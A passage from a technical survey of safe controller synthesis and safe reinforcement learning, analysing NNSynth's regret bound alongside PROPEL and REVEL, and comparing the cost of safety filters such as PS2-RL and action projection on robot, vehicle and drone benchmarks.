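$$\Psi^* = \arg\min_{\Psi \in \mathcal{S}} J(\Psi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr(\text{a run under } \Psi \text{ meets } \varphi) \ge p.$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of finite-state controllers, and $J(\Psi)$ is the cost of each state and input, averaged over the states the controlled system visits.

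In the running example, suppose the robot is at $(4.25, 4.25)$, just outside the goal, with one step left and a heading of 0.8, and the cost is the square of its speed. Without a specification it would stand still, at a cost of 0. If speeds come in steps of 0.1, it needs a speed of 0.9 to reach the goal with probability 19%, which raises the cost to 0.81. No method that meets the specification can avoid this cost. If a loose error bound adds a satisfaction margin of three percentage points, only full speed is enough, and the cost rises to 1. NNSynth would choose full speed even without the margin, because its synthesis step ignores the cost.

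### NNSynth's regret theorem

Regret is the average extra cost of the controllers found, compared with the best controller allowed. Suppose NNSynth's loop runs for K rounds after the first synthesis and produces the controllers $\Psi_1, \ldots, \Psi_K$. Let $\eta$ be the learning rate, which sets the size of each gradient step. As before, $\lambda$ is the cell size, L the network's Lipschitz constant and $\delta I$ how far the candidate inputs extend from the network's output. The theorem limits the regret to the order of

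$$\frac{1}{\eta}\Big(\frac{1}{K} + \delta I + \lambda L\Big) + \lambda L + \eta.$$

The proof starts from an ideal version of the loop, which takes a gradient step directly from the table $\Psi_k$ and then moves to the closest table. If the cost is convex, $\Psi_k$ costs more than $\Psi^*$ by at most

$$\int_X \big(\Psi_k(x) - \Psi^*(x)\big)^{\top} G_k(x)\,dx,$$

where $X$ is the state space and $G_k$ is the gradient of the cost at $\Psi_k$. A costly controller therefore has a gradient that points away from $\Psi^*$, and a step against the gradient brings it closer. The squared distance to $\Psi^*$ is finite at the start and cannot fall below zero, which limits the total extra cost over all rounds. Averaging over K rounds gives the term $1/(\eta K)$. The last term, $\eta$, covers overshooting, since each step has a finite length.

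NNSynth takes the step from the lifted network instead, so both the starting point and the gradient are slightly wrong. If the gradient of J has Lipschitz constant $c_J$, the resulting error is at most

$$(1 + \eta c_J)\,\|\mathrm{NN}_k - \Psi_k\|,$$

which is of order $\lambda L$ by the bound on the lift error. Synthesis then adds the projection error, of order $\delta I + \lambda L$.

Both errors matter more when the learning rate is small, since each round then makes less progress to set against them. A large learning rate overshoots. Sun and Shoukry balance the two with $\eta = \sqrt{1/K + \delta I + \lambda L}$, which gives a regret of order

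$$\lambda L + \sqrt{\frac{1}{K} + \delta I + \lambda L}.$$

More rounds reduce only the $1/K$ term. To reduce the rest, the designer needs smaller cells and a smaller neighbourhood.

### The bounds for PROPEL and REVEL

The theorem has nearly the same form as an earlier one for PROPEL. If $\epsilon$ limits the projection error, $\beta$ the bias of the gradient estimates and $\sigma^2$ their variance, *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* proves an expected regret over T rounds of order

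$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{T} + \epsilon} + \beta.$$

NNSynth's bound omits $\sigma$ because its proof uses the exact gradient, although the method estimates the gradient from simulated runs. The omission could matter because $\sigma$ can grow exponentially with task length in the worst case. PROPEL reduces the noise by adding only a small multiple $\kappa$ of its network to the program, which multiplies the first term by $\kappa$ but introduces a bias of order $\kappa^2$.

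PROPEL's general theorem takes the projection error $\epsilon$ as given. In NNSynth's version, Sun and Shoukry derive this error from the cell size and neighbourhood, which the designer controls.

For REVEL, Anderson and colleagues add a term $L_J\zeta$, where $L_J$ describes how smooth the cost is and $\zeta$ is an upper bound on how often the shield overrides the network. When the shield acts, the network's output does not affect the system, so the learner gets no information about how to improve the network.

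The printed proof drops a constant that does not shrink as $\zeta$ falls, but the gap is easy to close. The missing part of the gradient is the average of a quantity that is nonzero only when the shield acts. The proof already bounds that quantity, so the error is at most proportional to $\zeta$. A more practical limitation is that the theorem bounds the cost of the shields, whereas the deployed controller combines a shield with a network.

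### Where the assumptions fail

All three proofs need a cost that is convex in the controller, which means that averaging the inputs of two controllers gives a cost no higher than the average of their costs. Even a simple linear system can break this rule. Suppose a robot on a line starts at 1 and moves from $x$ to $x + u$ at each step, and the cost is the square of its distance from 0 after two steps. One controller applies $u = -x$ and then $u = x$, so the robot moves to 0 and stays there. Another applies $u = x$ and then $u = -x$, so the robot moves to 2 and then to 0. Both have a cost of 0, but their average never moves the robot and has a cost of 1. The problem is more obvious with an obstacle, because averaging a path above it and a path below it gives a path that hits it.

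NNSynth's theorem compares the controllers with the one that performs best on the control objective while meeting the specification, but the projection in the proof ignores the satisfaction probability. In practice, the loop stops at the first controller that passes the test, so every controller in the average, except perhaps the last, has failed it. Controllers that fail can easily perform well on the objective. For example, a robot that stands still uses no energy and has negative regret, even if it almost never reaches the goal.

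The bound covers only the average regret over all the controllers, but the designer deploys the last one. With ten controllers and an average regret of 1, the last can have a cost 10 above the optimum if the other nine match it. If the cost is convex, the designer could instead average the controllers' tables cell by cell. The averaged table's cost would be no higher than the average of their costs, but the table would need its own verification. In the main robot experiment, the first controller passed before the loop began, so the theorem does not cover it.

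Sun and Shoukry conclude that finer grids and more rounds can make the regret arbitrarily small. Their conclusion requires $\lambda L$ to go to zero, which does not happen if the table jumps between neighbouring cells. The theorem may be repairable in that case, because its proof only needs the root-mean-square lift error. In the earlier example of a jump in front of the obstacle, that error shrank as the cells got smaller.

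### Widening the neighbourhood

More candidate inputs per cell help synthesis to meet the specification but loosen the bound on the cost.

Sun and Shoukry do not evaluate their cost bound, but their proof contains the necessary constants. Let d be the largest distance between any two controllers and $L_J$ now the Lipschitz constant of the cost itself. The costs of any two controllers then differ by at most $L_J d$, which requires no theorem. If e is the bound on the projection error, the regret bound cannot fall below

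$$L_J\sqrt{2de},$$

even with unlimited rounds, a perfect lift and the best learning rate. The last column below gives this limit as a share of $L_J d$, leaving out the error from the cell size. It assumes that $\delta$ equals the spacing of the input grid in both benchmarks.

| Candidates per cell | Robot: satisfaction probability | Robot: time | Rooms: satisfaction probability | Rooms: time | Lowest possible cost bound |
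|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 55% | 21 s | 65% | 106 s | 45% |
| 16 | 81% | 24 s | 94% | 210 s | 63% |
| 49 | 90% | 31 s | 95% | 324 s | 84% |
| 100 | 96% | 48 s | 95% | 631 s | 100% |

With 100 candidates, the robot reaches its highest satisfaction probability, but the theorem gives no information about its cost. The published settings, $\delta = 0.1$ and $I = 10$, let each input component move by 1 in either direction, half its range. If the software searched only about half that far, as seems likely from the number of candidates, the figures in the last column fall by about 30%. Reducing the bound to a tenth of $L_J d$ would require a neighbourhood that extends only 0.01 in each direction, a tenth of a single step.

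In the room benchmark, going from 16 to 100 candidates triples the running time and raises the satisfaction probability by one percentage point, which suggests that a designer can often stop early. The actual loss in performance could be much smaller than the bound in both benchmarks, but Sun and Shoukry report only satisfaction probabilities and running times, not costs.

### When a safety requirement costs nothing

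Researchers in safe reinforcement learning have measured the loss in performance, mostly for the requirement "never enter an unsafe state". Their results depend heavily on whether the best-performing behaviour would break that requirement.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a suitable safety filter reduces performance no more than the safety requirement itself does. The paper's ideal filter uses the largest set of states from which the system can stay safe forever. It leaves an action unchanged if the system is certain to remain in that set and replaces it otherwise. Because the filter leaves every safe controller unchanged and makes every other controller safe, the best controller trained with it performs as well as the best safe controller.

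The theorem requires certainty, so it does not apply to the robot in the running example, which has Gaussian noise. The ideal filter is also hard to build because exact methods stop working beyond about six continuous state variables.

Oh and colleagues tested approximate filters on a simulated car with more than 40 observed variables. One filter simulates taking each proposed action and then switching to a fallback controller that tries to stop the car. It allows the action only if the simulated car stops safely. Training with this filter produced no violations in five runs on each of two tasks. The final return matched that of soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm, on one task and was higher on the other.

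This is good evidence that a filter doesn't have to hinder learning. But it doesn't show how much the requirement reduces performance, because the unfiltered runs ended at the first violation, so the car learned to avoid crashes in those runs too. In the task where the filter helped, the car had to follow a circle entirely inside the walls, so the ideal path was already safe.

An earlier benchmark study, *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), has a similar limitation. It compared ways of correcting unsafe actions on a pendulum and a simulated drone that had to hold a steady position. The unprotected learners still had safety violations after their training converged, while the protected ones had none. With a penalty for each correction, the protected learners earned more reward on the drone task than the average unprotected learner. A system that has settled at its target is far from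 danger, so the safety requirement could reduce performance only slightly.

### The cost of a cautious certificate

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) uses tasks in which the desired path leaves the safe region. A wheeled vehicle is meant to follow a curve that swings 2.5 metres to each side, but the vehicle must stay within 1.8 metres of the centre. A drone is meant to follow a vertical loop that rises half a metre above a ceiling it must not cross.

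PS2-RL relies on a backup controller that can return the system to a small region already proved safe. Engineers either write this controller by hand or train it with reinforcement learning. At each step, PS2-RL simulates the backup controller and moves the network's action to the closest one that keeps a safe return possible. The guarantee assumes known dynamics without noise.

The table shows typical tracking errors over ten training runs and the share of test episodes without a violation. CBF-RL enforces a control barrier function. Lagrangian SAC adjusts its safety penalty during training, and CPO is the constrained method that Anderson and colleagues compared with REVEL.

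| Method | Guaranteed safe | Vehicle: sideways error | Vehicle: safe episodes | Drone: position error | Drone: safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL, learned backup | Yes | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m | 100% |
| PS2-RL, hand-written backup | Yes | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m | 100% |
| CBF-RL | Yes | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m | 100% |
| SAC, high penalty | No | 1.11 m | 100% | 1.14 m | 99.9% |
| SAC, low penalty | No | 0.53 m | 1.8% | 1.00 m | 47.3% |
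| SAC, Lagrangian | No | 0.52 m | 30.0% | 1.94 m | 58.6% |
| CPO | No | 2.51 m | 64.2% | 10.62 m | 70.0% |

Some of the error is unavoidable because the curve goes beyond the lane limit. A vehicle that followed the curve perfectly up to the limit, then stayed there until the curve came back, would still have a root-mean-square error of 0.35 metres over each full cycle. PS2-RL's error is 0.18 metres above this minimum with the learned backup and 0.62 metres above it with the hand-written backup.

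The versions with learned and hand-written backups have the same guarantee and face the same requirement, so they perform differently because one certificate is more cautious. The learned backup can rescue the drone from 84% of the relevant states, compared with 60% for the hand-written one, so it lets the network fly closer to the ceiling. CBF-RL restricts the drone even more, because its barrier condition can use only thrust, not rotation, to avoid the ceiling.

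None of the methods without a guarantee tracked the path clearly better than PS2-RL with the learned backup, even when they broke the rule in most episodes. An ideal controller that ignored the limits would follow the vehicle's curve with almost no error, so these methods were evidently far from optimal, and their results don't show that safety improves tracking. Comparing a guaranteed controller with such a learner can hide how much the guarantee reduces performance. Anderson and colleagues' comparison of REVEL with DDPG has the same weakness.

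### Losses during training

Even a filter that allows the best safe controller can make that controller harder to find. In the earlier example of a robot approaching a wall, the highest permitted speed was 0.4. The filter changes proposed speeds of 0.6 and 1 to 0.4, and both earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't indicate that 0.6 was closer to being allowed. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this problem action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

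The effect depends on whether the projection is treated as part of the controller or part of the environment. If training passes gradients through the projection, as BarrierNet's does, the gradient in the blocked direction is zero. If the projection is part of the environment, the learner has to learn from experience that different proposals have the same result. Markgraf and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, both designs have the same optimal values, so any difference between them arises in training. In their experiments, aliasing did more damage when the projection was part of the controller. After they added a penalty for the distance between the proposed and corrected actions, that design matched or outperformed the other in a range of environments.

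The 2022 benchmark study also found that such penalties help, and that learners that needed fewer corrections often got higher rewards. In one pendulum test, the filter corrected 76% of the actions of a controller trained on the corrected actions instead of its own proposals, and the controller's average reward was −1.14. The same algorithm trained with a penalty needed practically no corrections and averaged −0.07.

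Adding the filter only after training also worsens performance. Yun and colleagues trained the drone's network without their projection and added it afterwards. The projection raised the share of safe episodes from none to all, but tracking was 41–45% worse than when the network had trained with it.

### The cost of a restricted class

A verifiable form can also be too simple to represent a good controller. PROPEL's racing experiments allow a direct comparison because they used the same loop for short programs built from PID controllers and for regression trees, which split the sensor readings into ranges and assign an output to each.

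| Median lap time (share of runs that crashed) | G-Track | E-Road | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG network | 79 s (24%) | 90 s (28%) | 101 s (40%) |
| PROPEL with trees | 78 s (4%) | 79 s (4%) | 110 s (16%) |
| PROPEL with programs | 94 s (4%) | 119 s (4%) | 147 s (12%) |

The trees were at least as fast as the network on two tracks and 9% slower on the third, while the programs were 19–46% slower than the network on all three. Most of the programs' slowdown therefore came from the language they were written in rather than from giving up a neural network. These lap times measure only the effect of switching to a verifiable form, without a safety guarantee.
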